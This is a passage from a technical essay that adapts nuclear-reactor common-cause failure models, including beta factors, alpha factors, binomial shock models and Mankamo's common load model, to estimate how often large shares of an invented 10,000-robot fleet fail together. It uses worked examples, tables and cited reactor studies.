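An operator with 50 technicians might prefer the last fleet to the second. A fleet-wide failure once in 23 years is a disaster, but the second fleet overwhelms the staff every three months. For the second fleet, the beta factor would predict an event of 100 or more robots only once in 23 years, about a hundredth of the true rate. Reactor analysts can usually treat the all-or-nothing assumption as cautious, because they mostly ask whether enough redundant machines will survive, and under that assumption every shared failure disables all of them. A fleet operator also needs to know about events that involve 1% of the robots.

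The 5% can still give an upper limit on how often large shared events happen. The fleet averages 438 shared failures a year, and each event that involves at least 1,000 robots accounts for at least 1,000 of them, so there can be at most 438/1,000 = 0.44 such events a year on average. The same division works for any size well above the handful of robots that misbehave by chance. The table's right-hand column therefore also gives the highest possible frequency of shared events of at least each size, provided that the 5% is right. Estimating how far below that limit a real fleet lies requires a model of how much of a large group fails.

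### Betas from other machines

The 5% may well be wrong, because engineers developed these betas for small sets of redundant hardware, often two to four copies, and mostly for random failures. The IEC checklist is a method for hardware-related common-cause failures, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). A fault that robots share through a learned model is not a hardware failure. There appears to be no measured β for a robot fleet.

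Common-cause failures can also be further apart in time in hardware than in software. In *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper, Wyman and Johnson argue that reactors have coped with past common-cause failures partly because hardware failures of this kind are often spread out in time, whereas identical software can fail all at once. Rausand gives the example of a room where rising humidity makes all the gas detectors more likely to fail, but they may fail a long time apart.

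A beta also depends on the time window used to define it. In a 2007 definition that Rausand quotes, failures count as common-cause if they occur within the same interval between tests. If that interval is a month, two gas detectors that fail three weeks apart within it add to beta, although they would be separate failures under the example fleet's one-hour window. A hardware beta could therefore be too high for robots that fail at different times, as each meets its own trigger. It could be far too low for robots whose shared software fails at a particular date and time.

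### Using it as a screen

The best reasons to use the beta factor are that it is quick to calculate and that it errs toward caution when estimating the loss of a whole group. If the chosen β is at least as high as the true share, shared failures cannot take out the entire fleet more often than βQ, however they are distributed. An operator can calculate this limit in a minute, before commissioning any tests. If the limit is tolerable, the operator does not need to refine the estimate of total failure, but smaller events still need the limits worked out above.

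The screen depends on choosing a high enough β. For hardware, 0.1 is a reasonable choice. For shared software, any upper bound below 1 needs evidence, and β = 1 means that every failure is fleet-wide. The example fleet has three failure modes with different rates, and the screen gives a different answer for each.

| Failure mode | Chance per robot per hour | Whole fleet at once, β = 0.1 | Whole fleet at once, β = 1 |
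|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 in 1,000 | once in 14 months | once in 6 weeks |
| Acts wrongly | 1 in 10,000 | once in 11 years | once in 14 months |
| Acts dangerously | 1 in 1,000,000 | once in 1,100 years | once in 114 years |

*Illustration: upper limits for the invented fleet, treated as one group.*

An operator whose warehouse can stand idle for an afternoon might accept the whole fleet stopping once in 14 months. Once in six weeks would be harder to accept, so the operator would want evidence that β is well below 1. Dangerous actions are the rarest, but even once in 1,100 years may be too often if 10,000 robots could exceed their speed or force limits within the same hour. An operator who gets that result has to find out which shared causes could reach the whole fleet and how many robots each would affect.

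## Count events by size with alpha factors

The beta-factor model cannot estimate how often 1,000 robots out of 10,000 will misbehave together, because it only covers events that affect one robot or all of them. In 1987, Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed the alpha-factor model, which gives each event size its own parameter. O'Connor and Mosleh attribute its quick spread through the nuclear industry to the software and event data that supported it, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. The NRC now uses it in its plant models. NASA's Constellation program, a plan for crewed flights to the Moon, also required it, according to Stott, Britton and colleagues in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*.

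### Shares of events

An alpha factor, α_k, is the share of failure events in a group that involve exactly k components:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

Here m is the number of components in the group, and n_k is the number of recorded events in which exactly k of them failed. A component that fails alone counts as an event of size one, so the alpha factors add up to 1. For example, *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) counts about 145 separate failures of emergency diesel generators to start at US plants, and one event that disabled both generators of a pair. For a pair, α_2 is therefore about 1/146, or 0.0068. Analysts can calculate this from records of past failures without knowing how many times anyone tried to start a generator.

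An alpha factor is the share of failure events that involve a given number of components, while the beta factor is the share of component failures that have a shared cause. Suppose a plant's groups of three pumps have had 100 failure events, of which 95 involved one pump, three involved two pumps and two involved all three. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, so shared causes account for 5% of events. The same events include 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 pump failures, 12 of which had a shared cause. The beta factor is therefore 12/107, or 11.2%, which is higher than 5% because each shared event counts as two or three pump failures.

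### Three pumps worked through

To put shared failures into a fault tree, an analyst needs Q_k, the probability that one cause fails a particular set of k components and no others. As in the Basic Parametric Model, the total failure probability of each pump in a group of three is

Q = Q_1 + 2Q_2 + Q_3

In a group of m components, each one belongs to C(m−1, k−1) sets of size k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The alpha factors then give

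Q_k = [k / C(m−1, k−1)] × (α_k / α_t) × Q

where α_t = α_1 + 2α_2 + … + mα_m is the average number of components that fail in an event. For the pumps, α_t is 1.07. The quantity kα_k/α_t is the share of component failures that come from events of size k, which for the three sizes of pump event is 95/107, 6/107 and 6/107. Dividing by C(m−1, k−1) spreads that share over all the sets of size k that include the pump in question.

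If each pump has a total failure probability of 0.001, then

- Q_1 = 0.95/1.07 × 0.001 = 0.000888,
- Q_2 = (2/2) × 0.03/1.07 × 0.001 = 0.000028, and
- Q_3 = 3 × 0.02/1.07 × 0.001 = 0.000056.

Adding Q_1, twice Q_2 and Q_3 gives back 0.001.

If the plant needs only one pump, the system fails when all three are down. That can happen through three separate failures, through one separate failure and a shared failure of the other two (in three ways), or through one cause that fails them all:

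P(all three fail) = Q_1³ + 3Q_1Q_2 + Q_3

The result is 0.0000562, nearly all of it from Q_3. The beta factor of 0.112 would give about 0.000112, twice as much, because the beta-factor model counts every shared failure of two pumps as a failure of three. If the plant needs two pumps, the system fails when any two are lost, with a probability of approximately 3Q_1² + 3Q_2 + Q_3, or 0.000143.

The Multiple Greek Letter model expresses the same information with different parameters. β is the probability that the cause of a component's failure is shared with at least one other component, and γ is the probability that a cause shared with at least one other is shared with at least two. Larger groups need more parameters. For three pumps, Q_1 = (1 − β)Q, Q_2 = ½β(1 − γ)Q and Q_3 = βγQ. The pumps in the example have β = 0.112 and γ = 0.5, which give the same three probabilities as before. The NRC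 says these parameters are difficult to derive directly from data, so analysts calculate them from alpha factors.

### Tests in turn or all at once

The NRC's own models use a simpler formula:

Q_k = [1 / C(m−1, k−1)] × α_k × Q

This formula is for staggered testing, in which a plant tests its pumps in turn. If a pump passes, the staff wait until the next pump's turn, and if it fails, they test all the others immediately. The longer formula above is for non-staggered testing, in which the staff test every pump in one session. The two formulas give noticeably different results for the same alpha factors.

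| Probability | Non-staggered formula | Staggered formula |
|---|---|---|
| A given pump fails alone (Q_1) | 0.000888 | 0.000950 |
| A shared cause fails a given pair (Q_2) | 0.000028 | 0.000015 |
| A shared cause fails all three (Q_3) | 0.000056 | 0.000020 |
| All three pumps are down | 0.000056 | 0.000020 |
| At least two pumps are down | 0.000143 | 0.000068 |

*Illustration: three pumps with Q = 0.001 and alpha factors of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.*

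The difference comes from how many chances the staff have to find a shared failure. When pump A passes its test, they know no shared failure involving A is present. Over one cycle of staggered tests, they check for a joint failure of A and B twice, on A's turn and on B's, and for a failure of all three pumps three times. Staff have k chances per cycle to find an event of size k, so a given number of recorded events implies a probability k times lower. Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, find that testing in turn can reduce the average probability of a k-component event by up to that factor.

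Stott and colleagues object to how analysts use the staggered formula. The Constellation analysts could not agree on a testing assumption, so the program let each part of the project choose its own. When a study compared two designs, the one analyzed with the staggered formula looked safer, partly because of the formula. Stott and colleagues recommend the non-staggered formula for all NASA work, however the hardware is tested. They also show that the alpha factors themselves depend on the testing, so with staggered tests an analyst should divide each count n_k by k before calculating the shares.

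For the pumps, that correction turns 95, 3 and 2 events into 95, 1.5 and 0.67. Entering the corrected shares in the non-staggered formula gives the same probabilities as entering the original shares in the staggered one. The two formulas therefore differ only in their assumption about how the plants that supplied the records tested their equipment, and Degonish notes that event databases generally do not include this information. For diesel generators the testing method is fairly clear, since US plants' operating rules lead them to test the generators in turn.

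For a pair of generators that must start, Degonish estimates an α_2 of 0.0087 after adding older data on many kinds of equipment. With a total failure probability of 0.00222, the chance that a shared cause keeps both from starting is 0.0000382 by the non-staggered formula and 0.0000193 by the staggered formula. Degonish's final results table lists 0.0000191 for the non-staggered case, almost the same as the staggered figure, because it leaves out the factor k = 2 in the paper's own formula.

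A fleet in continuous use needs the non-staggered formula. All the robots work during the same hours, so each possible set of them has one chance per hour to fail together, and a failure such as putting parts in the wrong bins is visible when it happens. Staggered tests matter for equipment that can be broken for weeks before anyone notices, which includes some parts of a robot. If technicians check emergency-stop buttons on a few robots each day, the staggered formula could be right for button failures.

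### Too many combinations

A group of m components has 2^m − 1 possible sets of failed components, because each component either fails or does not, leaving out the case where none fail. Three pumps have 7 such sets, six have 63, and a hundred have about 10^30. For 10,000 robots, the number of sets has 3,011 digits.

A fault tree needs a separate event for each set of failed components, since losing pumps A and B may disable a cooling line that losing A and C would not. NUREG/CR-5485 offers a shortcut for large groups. In its example of 12 components, the analyst keeps the single failures, pairs and triples, and counts every event of four or more as a failure of all 12. That leaves 12 + 66 + 220 + 1 = 299 sets instead of 4,095. The shortcut overstates the plant's risk, which is usually acceptable in a reactor assessment, but in a fleet of 10,000 robots it would count a fault in four robots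 as a fault in all of them.

Even without a fault tree, an analyst would need 10,000 alpha factors for the fleet, one for each event size. The analyst can't estimate them from reactor records, which cover groups of only a few machines. In a group of four generators, α_4 describes the loss of every generator, but in the fleet it describes a minor incident. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) names extrapolation between group sizes as a key challenge for alpha factors even for reactor components.

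### Count robots without naming them

For staffing, it seldom matters which robots misbehave, so an analyst can add the sets together. There are C(m, k) sets of size k, each with probability Q_k, and C(m, k) equals (m/k) × C(m−1, k−1). When the analyst multiplies Q_k by C(m, k), the enormous numbers cancel:

frequency of events of size k = C(m, k) × Q_k = α_k × mQ/α_t

Adding up all sizes gives

frequency of events of any size = mQ/α_t

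On average, mQ robots start to misbehave per hour, and each event involves α_t robots. Dividing mQ by α_t gives the average number of events per hour. The alpha factors are the distribution of event sizes, and the analyst can list as few or as many sizes as the evidence supports. This applies a formula from reactor practice to robots, but the derivation is only algebra.

It also does not require the robots to be alike, because the average number of failures per hour always equals the number of events per hour times their average size, whichever robots are involved. If the makers' robots differ in reliability, Q is the average over the fleet. The standard model does assume that all members of a group are interchangeable and that any cause could spread to the whole group, and O'Connor and Mosleh list both assumptions among its limitations. Both are false for the example fleet, where a defect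 in maker C's own software cannot reach maker A's robots.

In the example fleet, mQ is one robot per hour, or 8,760 a year. Suppose that 99% of events involve one robot, 0.9% involve 10, 0.09% involve 1,000 and 0.01% involve the whole fleet. The average event size is

α_t = 1 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.009 + 1,000 × 0.0009 + 10,000 × 0.0001 = 2.98

so the fleet has 8,760/2.98, or about 2,940, events a year.

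| Robots in the event | Share of events | Events per year | Robot failures per year | Share of robot failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 2,910 | 2,910 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 26 | 265 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 2.6 | 2,646 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.29 (one in 3.4 years) | 2,940 | 34% |

*Illustration: the invented fleet, with invented event shares.*

Only 1% of events have a shared cause, but they produce two thirds of all robot failures, so the equivalent beta factor is 0.67. The largest events, one in ten thousand, account for a third of all failures. If an operator filed one report per event, 99 of every 100 reports would concern a single robot.

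The operator could also get the failure rate wrong. In about three years out of four, no fleet-wide event happens, and the robots misbehave about 5,800 times instead of 8,760. An operator who estimated Q from one such year would typically put it a third too low, while one who used a year with a fleet-wide event would put it far too high.

The NUREG/CR-5485 shortcut would greatly overstate how often events affect this whole fleet. If the analyst kept each event's frequency but counted every event with four or more robots as fleet-wide, the estimate would be 29 fleet-wide events a year, compared with one every 3.4 years in the table. The operator would probably dismiss that estimate as absurd, and might then overlook the 2.6 events a year that do involve 1,000 robots.

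An operator with a good incident log can avoid some of these difficulties by starting from the number of events. If the log shows 2,940 events a year, multiplying by the share of each size gives the frequencies without using Q. This also helps when conditions change. Suppose the makers eliminate half of the fleet-wide events. If the analyst halves the alpha factor for those events, adds the difference to the one for single failures and leaves Q unchanged, the formula raises single failures from 2,910 to about 3,500 a year, although nothing has made them more common. Changing a beta factor without changing Q causes the same error.

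The four event sizes are placeholders. Real events would have many sizes in between, and the share that are very large would be hard to estimate because a one-year log has only a one in four chance of containing a very large event.

### Separate alpha factors for separate causes

The table also does not show which shared part causes the large events, so an operator cannot use it to decide which part to fix. For reactors, O'Connor and Mosleh solve this problem by calculating alpha factors separately for each cause. In their model, a gamma factor (unrelated to the Greek letter γ above) is the share of failure events that could spread through a particular coupling factor, and a partial alpha factor is the share of those events that involve k components.

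In one example with three pumps, pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a location, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. Maintenance causes 35% of pump failure events, and 3% of those involve two pumps. The environment causes 50%, and 5.69% of those involve two pumps. The alpha factor for pumps 1 and 2 is therefore 0.35 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.0569, or 0.039. Installation causes the other 15%, and 0.7% of those involve two pumps, so the alpha factor for pumps 1 and 3 is 0.001.

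A fleet operator could do the same, replacing maintenance and installation with foundation model M, the perception component P and each maker's software. Each shared part would then have its own list of event sizes, and no event in M could involve more than the 8,000 robots that carry it. However, each list needs its own data, and O'Connor and Mosleh acknowledge that dividing the records by cause makes estimation harder when data are limited.

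### A beta is not an alpha

A beta factor of 0.05 and an alpha factor of 0.05 describe very different fleets. Suppose, as in the beta-factor model, that events involve either one robot or all of them. An analyst can then convert one number into the other:

α_m = β / [m(1 − β) + β]

β = mα_m / [1 − α_m + mα_m]

| Group size | Alpha factor equivalent to β = 0.05 | Beta factor equivalent to α_m = 0.05 |
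|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000053 | 0.998 |

For a pair of pumps, confusing β with α_m gives an answer wrong by a factor of about two, which is easy to miss among the other uncertainties. For the fleet, β = 0.05 means about one event in 190,000 involves every robot, while α_m = 0.05 means one event in 20 does.

With β = 0.05, the example fleet has 0.044 fleet-wide events a year, or one in 23 years. If the analyst enters 0.05 as an alpha factor and keeps Q the same, the average event size is 0.95 + 500 = 501 robots, and the fleet has 17.5 events a year. Of these, 0.87 are fleet-wide, or one every 14 months. The error multiplies the frequency of fleet-wide events by 20. The increase could not be larger, because there would be only 0.876 such events a year even if every failure were fleet-wide. An alert operator would notice the mistake, because it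 implies about 17 single failures a year, while β = 0.05 implies more than 8,000.

The opposite mistake, reading an alpha factor as a beta factor, is more dangerous. In the fleet with four event sizes, the alpha factor for fleet-wide events is 0.0001, and such an event happens every 3.4 years. An analyst who took 0.0001 for a beta factor would predict one every 11,400 years. The analyst would also predict about 8,760 single failures a year, which is three times too high but would look plausible because it matches the robots' average failure rate.

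Applying the staggered formula to event shares from a working fleet produces this second error. Krcal and Bäckström's derivation shows that α_k in that formula equals C(m−1, k−1) × Q_k/Q, which is a share of one component's failures, like a beta factor. For the event that fails the whole group, the formula reduces to Q_m = α_m × Q, which again gives one event in 11,400 years. The choice of formula changes the answer by a factor of about two for two diesel generators and about 3,400 for this fleet. Analysts therefore need to check which formula their reactor software uses before they enter alpha factors from a fleet's incident log.

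## Model how much of a large group fails

Alpha-factor models require the share of failure events that involve one robot, two robots, and so on, but a fleet's records contain too few large events to estimate all of these shares. Other models instead use a few parameters to describe how a shared cause affects the members of a group. Reactor analysts have applied these models to groups of ten valves and of more than a hundred control rods. These groups are still small compared with a fleet, but much closer to it in size than a pair of pumps.

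### Shocks that treat every component alike

W. E. Vesely proposed the binomial failure rate model in 1977. Shocks strike the whole group at a steady rate, and in each shock every component fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. Components can also fail singly between shocks. If μ shocks strike a group of m components per year, the number of events per year in which exactly k of them fail (for k of 2 or more) is

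μ × C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m−k)

In a group of four generators with p = 0.2, 41% of shocks cause no failure, another 41% cause one, 15% cause two, 2.6% cause three and 0.16% cause all four. Nobody notices the shocks that cause no failure, and a shock that fails one generator looks much like an ordinary breakdown. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood, 1980) shows how to estimate the parameters from the observed events.

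The model tends to underestimate how often all components fail together. In Atwood's example, which used control rod data from boiling water reactors, the estimate of p was between 0.4% and 4%, so a typical shock would make only a few rods in a hundred fail. Yet Atwood also mentions a report of 96 control rods that failed to insert fully. The reporter gave oil leaking past 96 independent piston seals as a possible cause. Atwood did not believe in such a coincidence and assumed that the reporter had missed a common cause.

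To allow for such events, Atwood added lethal shocks, which have their own rate and fail every component. The model has four parameters: the rate of single failures, the rate of ordinary shocks, p, and the rate of lethal shocks. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, tested this model against the beta factor and other methods on simulated data as sparse as real plant records. The binomial estimates were the best for extremely small joint failure probabilities. But when the simulated failures did not follow the binomial pattern, the binomial estimates could be too low, whereas the beta factor estimates were sometimes too high by several orders of magnitude.

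The binomial pattern is a problem for a large fleet because it makes ordinary shocks all about the same size. With p = 0.2, a shock to 10,000 robots fails 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 40, so about 99% of shocks would fail between 1,900 and 2,100 robots. Suppose that shared causes produce 5% of the example fleet's failures, or 438 a year, and that a lethal shock strikes once a century. Ordinary shocks then have to come about once in six years to make up the rest. In the worst hour of most years, 6 or 7 robots would misbehave. In a year with a shock, the worst hour would have about 2,000 or all 10,000 misbehaving, and almost never 500 or 5,000.

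That gap comes from the assumption that p is the same in every shock. Chance alone produces a range of event sizes in a group of four, but it averages out in a group of 10,000, where one event can be much larger than another only if the shocks themselves differ.

### Shocks of different strength

Letting p vary from shock to shock fixes this. Chance still averages out within each shock, so the affected fraction (the share of the group that fails in a given event) is almost exactly that shock's p. The probability distribution an analyst chooses for p therefore also determines the distribution of event sizes.

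For example, p could follow a beta distribution, which has nothing to do with the beta factor. One beta distribution with an average of 0.2 has a simple formula for the chance that the affected fraction exceeds x:

P(fraction > x) = 1 − 1.5x^0.5 + 0.5x^1.5

| Robots that misbehave in a shock | Chance if p is always 0.2 | Chance if p varies around an average of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 100% | 85% |
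| More than 1,000 | 100% | 54% |
| More than 2,000 | 50% | 37% |
| More than 5,000 | practically 0 | 12% |
| More than 9,000 | practically 0 | 0.4% |

*Illustration: one shock to the invented fleet of 10,000 robots.*

Both versions have the same average event size, so 438 shared failures a year means a shock about every 4.6 years in either one. But when p varies, more than half the fleet misbehaves in the same hour about once every 39 years.

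The weak point is the choice of distribution, because distributions with the same average of 0.2 differ most in how often they produce very large events. Some reactor analysts use several kinds of shock, each with its own p. In *Extended Common Load Model*, Mankamo (2017) estimates that this approach needs at least six parameters for groups of more than ten. His own model has four and derives the variation in p from a physical picture.

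### Stress and strength

Tuomas Mankamo first published the Common Load Model in 1977. In the model, all components in a group face the same stress when they have to work. Each has its own strength and fails if the stress exceeds it. Nobody knows the stress or the strengths in advance, so the analyst gives each a probability distribution.

A simplified case shows how the calculation works. Suppose that 99% of demands are mild, and that a component fails in a mild demand with probability 0.001. The other 1% are harsh, and a component then fails with probability 0.3. Once the analyst knows which kind of demand it is, the components fail independently, so the chances multiply within each kind:

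- a given component fails with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00399;
- two given components both fail with probability 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.00090;
- four given components all fail with probability 0.000081.

Four independent components with the same individual reliability would all fail with a probability of about 0.00000000025, some 300,000 times lower. In the model, each failure also raises the probability that other components have failed, because it is evidence that the demand was harsh. If one component has failed, the chance that a second has failed is 23%, and if two have failed, the chance that a third has failed is 30%.

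With a continuous range of stresses, the sum becomes an integral. The probability that m specific components all fail is

P(m) = ∫ f_S(x) × [F_R(x)]^m dx

where f_S(x) is the probability density of the stress at level x, and F_R(x) is the chance that a component's strength is below x. The term in square brackets does the same job as p in the binomial model, except that it now depends on the stress.

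Mankamo shows that stress can include anything that weakens all the components at once, not just physical load, and that strength can include anything that differs between them. For a robot fleet, stress might include a new kind of package or an update that made every copy of a model less reliable. Strength might include each robot's camera position and the tuning its maker gave it. Dependence is weak when strengths vary widely, because one level of stress will seldom make many components fail. If the components are nearly identical, a stress that makes one fail will probably make most of them fail.

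### The extreme load

Mankamo's original version uses normal distributions and has two parameters. One is the total failure probability. The other is a correlation coefficient, the share of the combined variance that comes from the stress:

c = (variance of stress) / (variance of stress + variance of strength)

A correlation of 0 means that the components fail independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they all fail or all survive. The two-parameter model fit small groups but not large ones, where many components failed at once more often than the model predicted. Similarly, a correlation fitted to pairs of learned models understates how often many of them fail together.

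In the late 1980s Mankamo therefore added a second, rarer kind of stress, the extreme load. It accounts for most failures of many components, while the base load accounts for most failures of one or two. Mankamo suggests that the extreme load could represent environmental shocks, latent design faults, systematic maintenance errors or a combination of them.

| Parameter | Meaning | Typical value for reactor components |
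|---|---|---|
| p_tot | Total failure probability of one component | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per demand |
| p_xtr | The part of p_tot that comes from the extreme load | 1% to 5% of p_tot |
| c_co | Correlation under the base load | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| c_cx | Correlation under the extreme load | 0.6 to 0.9 |

To keep the model to four parameters, Mankamo fixed the average extreme load at one standard deviation below the average strength. An extreme load of average severity therefore causes about 16% of the components to fail. Unlike a lethal shock, an extreme load can make only a few components fail, or nearly all of them.

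Ten pilot valves at the Olkiluoto reactors in Finland show the difference this makes. The valves help release steam pressure, and each fails in 4% of demands. The extreme load accounts for 0.3 percentage points of that 4%.

| Specific valves that all fail | If valves were independent | Base load only | Base and extreme load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.60% | 0.82% |
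| 5 | 0.00001% | 0.035% | 0.17% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.0036% | 0.11% |

The extreme load causes fewer than one in ten single failures but 96% of the failures of all ten valves. The evidence for the bottom row is thin, because the records cover only 34 demands, in which the analysts counted a total equivalent to 0.05 complete failures. Mankamo reports that the extreme load was clearly visible wherever there were enough data, but says that data on large failures are usually sparse, in which case he advises leaving c_cx at 0.8.

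### The same parameters for any subgroup

The integral contains m, the number of components that fail, but not the size of the group. So the chance that three particular valves fail is the same whether the analyst counts them in a group of ten or of eight. Mankamo calls this subgroup invariance.

Reactor analysts need the property because a reactor does not always use all its valves. To bring the pressure down quickly, the Olkiluoto reactors opened eight of the ten, and the operation failed if five or more of those eight did not open. With one power supply out for maintenance, only six could open, and three failures were enough for the operation to fail. The same four parameters cover both cases, whereas an analyst has to convert alpha factors for a group of ten before applying them to a group of eight or six.

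For a fleet operator, the model's most useful property is that its parameters don't depend on fleet size. The correlation and other parameters estimated from a pilot with 500 robots would still apply after the fleet had grown to 10,000. This holds only if the new robots are like the old ones and face the same stress, and if the pilot ran long enough to include the rare loads.

When the members of a group are not alike, the model needs another parameter. Olkiluoto's modernization added valves of an improved design alongside the old ones. Analysts assumed that a fraction z of the shared causes could affect both designs and that the rest could affect only one. The probability that given numbers of old and new valves fail is then z times the result for a single common stress, plus (1 − z) times the result for two separate stresses. Makers A and B tune the same foundation model differently, so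 their robots resemble the old and new valves. An operator would have to find z by testing. Olkiluoto also had little operating experience against which to check such additions to the model.

### A precedent with 169 control rods

The largest groups that analysts have applied the model to in print seem to be sets of control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction when they slide into the core. *Common Cause Failure Analysis of Hydraulic Scram and Control Rod Systems* (Mankamo, 1996) covers nine Swedish and two Finnish boiling water reactors with 109 to 169 rods each. In an emergency shutdown, or scram, high-pressure water drives the rods in. If that fails, electric motors can screw them in more slowly.

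A reactor can shut down even if a few control rods fail to insert, so the analyst first has to decide how many failures would prevent shutdown. That number depends on where the failed rods are. At some plants, as few as three neighboring rods could be enough, but if the failures are scattered at random, it takes about 25% of the rods. That many scattered failures probably include a critical cluster of neighboring rods.

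The records covered 135 reactor-years and 303 scrams, or almost 40,000 insertions of individual rods. The motor drive alone failed 124 times, the hydraulic drive alone 7 times, and both together twice, counting one event from an earlier period. Most shared failures were small. Within two-week windows, the interval between tests, two motor drives failed in eleven cases, four in one and five in another. The largest hydraulic event affected seven rods during startup tests at Ringhals 1 in 1993, after maintenance staff fitted new graphite seals and put the drives through fewer practice movements than usual.

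A shared cause affected far more rods in September 1990, when metal powder in one of the Finnish reactors slowed 24 of its 121 control rods or jammed them in the fully inserted position. That is the safe position, so the event did not count as a failure to shut down.

The study's summary estimates the probability of a large shared failure at about 1 in 10,000 per demand for the motor drives alone and about 1 in 1,000,000 for both drives together. For the narrower case in which 25% or more of the rods fail at scattered positions, the estimates are 8 in a million and 2 in ten million, respectively. One worked example is Barsebäck in Sweden, where each reactor has 109 rods.

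| Rods that fail to insert by either drive | Probability per million demands |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2,880 |
| 5 or more | 25 |
| 10 or more | 2.7 |
| 25 or more | 0.18 |
| 50 or more | 0.094 |
| All 109 | 0.006 |

If the rods failed independently, the chance of losing 25 or more would be about 1 in 10^88. The model's estimate falls steeply up to about 20 rods and then flattens, because beyond that the extreme load causes most of the failures. The extreme load accounts for only 0.3% of single failures here, but for roughly three quarters of the cases with 25 or more failures and practically all of those with 50 or more. Because the curve is flat there, doubling the criterion from 25 rods to 50 only halves the probability, so its exact value matters less.

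These figures are extrapolations. No event in the records came close to 25 rods failing to insert, and 303 scrams are too few to confirm a probability of 1 in a million. Other studies that Mankamo compares reached very different results for boiling water reactors, though their failure criteria also differed. The assessment of Forsmark 3, which relied on engineering judgment, gave 1 in 100 million. A German study that extended the binomial failure rate model gave 29 in a million, 2,900 times as high.

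Mankamo also made a judgment about position, keeping an earlier assumption that 10% of shared causes mainly affect neighboring rods. The records showed only a slight tendency for neighbors to fail together. That 10% of causes produces nearly half of the final estimate for Barsebäck, 0.45 in a million. In a fleet, robots at the same site could be like neighboring rods, and a small share of site-specific causes might matter as much.

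### A formula for very large groups

The integral is hard to compute for a hundred rods because ordinary computer arithmetic loses accuracy when it adds and subtracts the very large numbers of combinations. The calculation is simpler for 10,000 robots because the analyst no longer needs to count combinations.

Start with the two-parameter version. Robot i misbehaves in a given hour if

√r × Z + √(1 − r) × E_i > t

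Z is the shared stress in that hour and E_i is the robot's own weakness. Both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The correlation r is the share of the variance that comes from the stress, so it is the same as Mankamo's c. The left side also follows the standard normal distribution, so the threshold t is the value it exceeds with probability Q, the total failure probability. This gives t = −Φ⁻¹(Q), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For Q = 1 in 10,000, t is 3.719.

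Now suppose the stress in some hour is z. A robot misbehaves if E_i exceeds (t − √r × z)/√(1 − r), which has the probability

p(z) = Φ([√r × z − t] / √(1 − r))

Given z, the robots misbehave independently, so in a very large fleet the affected fraction is almost exactly p(z). The averaging that made the binomial model useless for a fleet is now an advantage, because only the distribution of z matters. Since p(z) rises with z, the worst hours are the ones with the highest stress. The fraction that the fleet exceeds with probability q in any one hour is therefore

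x = Φ([Φ⁻¹(Q) + √r × Φ⁻¹(1 − q)] / √(1 − r))

Bankers use the same formula for loans. *Loan portfolio value* (Vasicek, 2002) assumes that a borrower defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes, and that one common factor affects all the borrowers' assets. As the number of loans grows, the fraction that default approaches a fixed distribution, from which the formula above follows. Vasicek had described this result in technical notes by 1987.

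### The example fleet

For the level that the fleet exceeds in one hour a year on average, q is 1/8,760 and Φ⁻¹(1 − q) is 3.685. With r = 0.3, the numerator is −3.719 + 0.548 × 3.685 = −1.700. Dividing by √0.7, or 0.837, gives −2.032, and Φ(−2.032) is 0.021, so the level is about 210 robots.

| Correlation r | Exceeded in one hour a year | In one hour every 10 years | In one hour every 100 years |
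|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 61 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 210 | 470 | 880 |
| 0.5 | 580 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

*Illustration: 10,000 robots in one group, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of starting to misbehave.*

If robots misbehaved independently, the number misbehaving at once would exceed 6 or 7 about once a year. The three correlations span the range that Mankamo gives for the base load on reactor components, but nobody knows whether robots fall within that range. The formula also ignores random variation around the expected number, which matters only for small counts. In an hour when the expected number is 36, the actual number could easily be 30 or 42.

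The correlation of 0.3 applies to the hidden stress and weakness, and its effect on any two robots is hard to see. If one robot misbehaves, the chance that a given other robot will too in the same hour is about 1 in 250. That is 40 times the usual 1 in 10,000, but an engineer watching two robots would still almost never see them fail together.

The operator could more easily notice the quiet hours. With r = 0.3, no robot misbehaves in about 80% of hours, compared with 37% if the robots were independent. The average is still one robot an hour, so the failures are concentrated in fewer, worse hours.

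The results are sensitive to r. More than 1,000 robots would misbehave in the same hour about once in 170 years if r is 0.3, and about once in 3.3 years if r is 0.5.

Mankamo designed the model for standby equipment that must respond on demand, so applying it to single hours goes beyond its intended use. He says that using it for failures that become apparent in normal operation would be "rather artificial". He also warns against applying it to an hourly failure rate and then multiplying by the number of hours, because that treats the stress in each hour as unrelated to the stress in the hour before. That assumption could be wrong for a fleet, where a confusing new package design could cause trouble for days.

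This objection only partly undermines the table's figures. Even if bad hours come in clusters, their average number per year depends only on the stress in a typical hour, provided that r and Q are right for a one-hour window. Clustering does change how the bad hours are spread over time. If high stress tends to last ten hours, the level in the one-hour-a-year column would be exceeded for about ten hours in a row once a decade, and most years would look better than the table suggests.

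### A rare shock to the whole fleet

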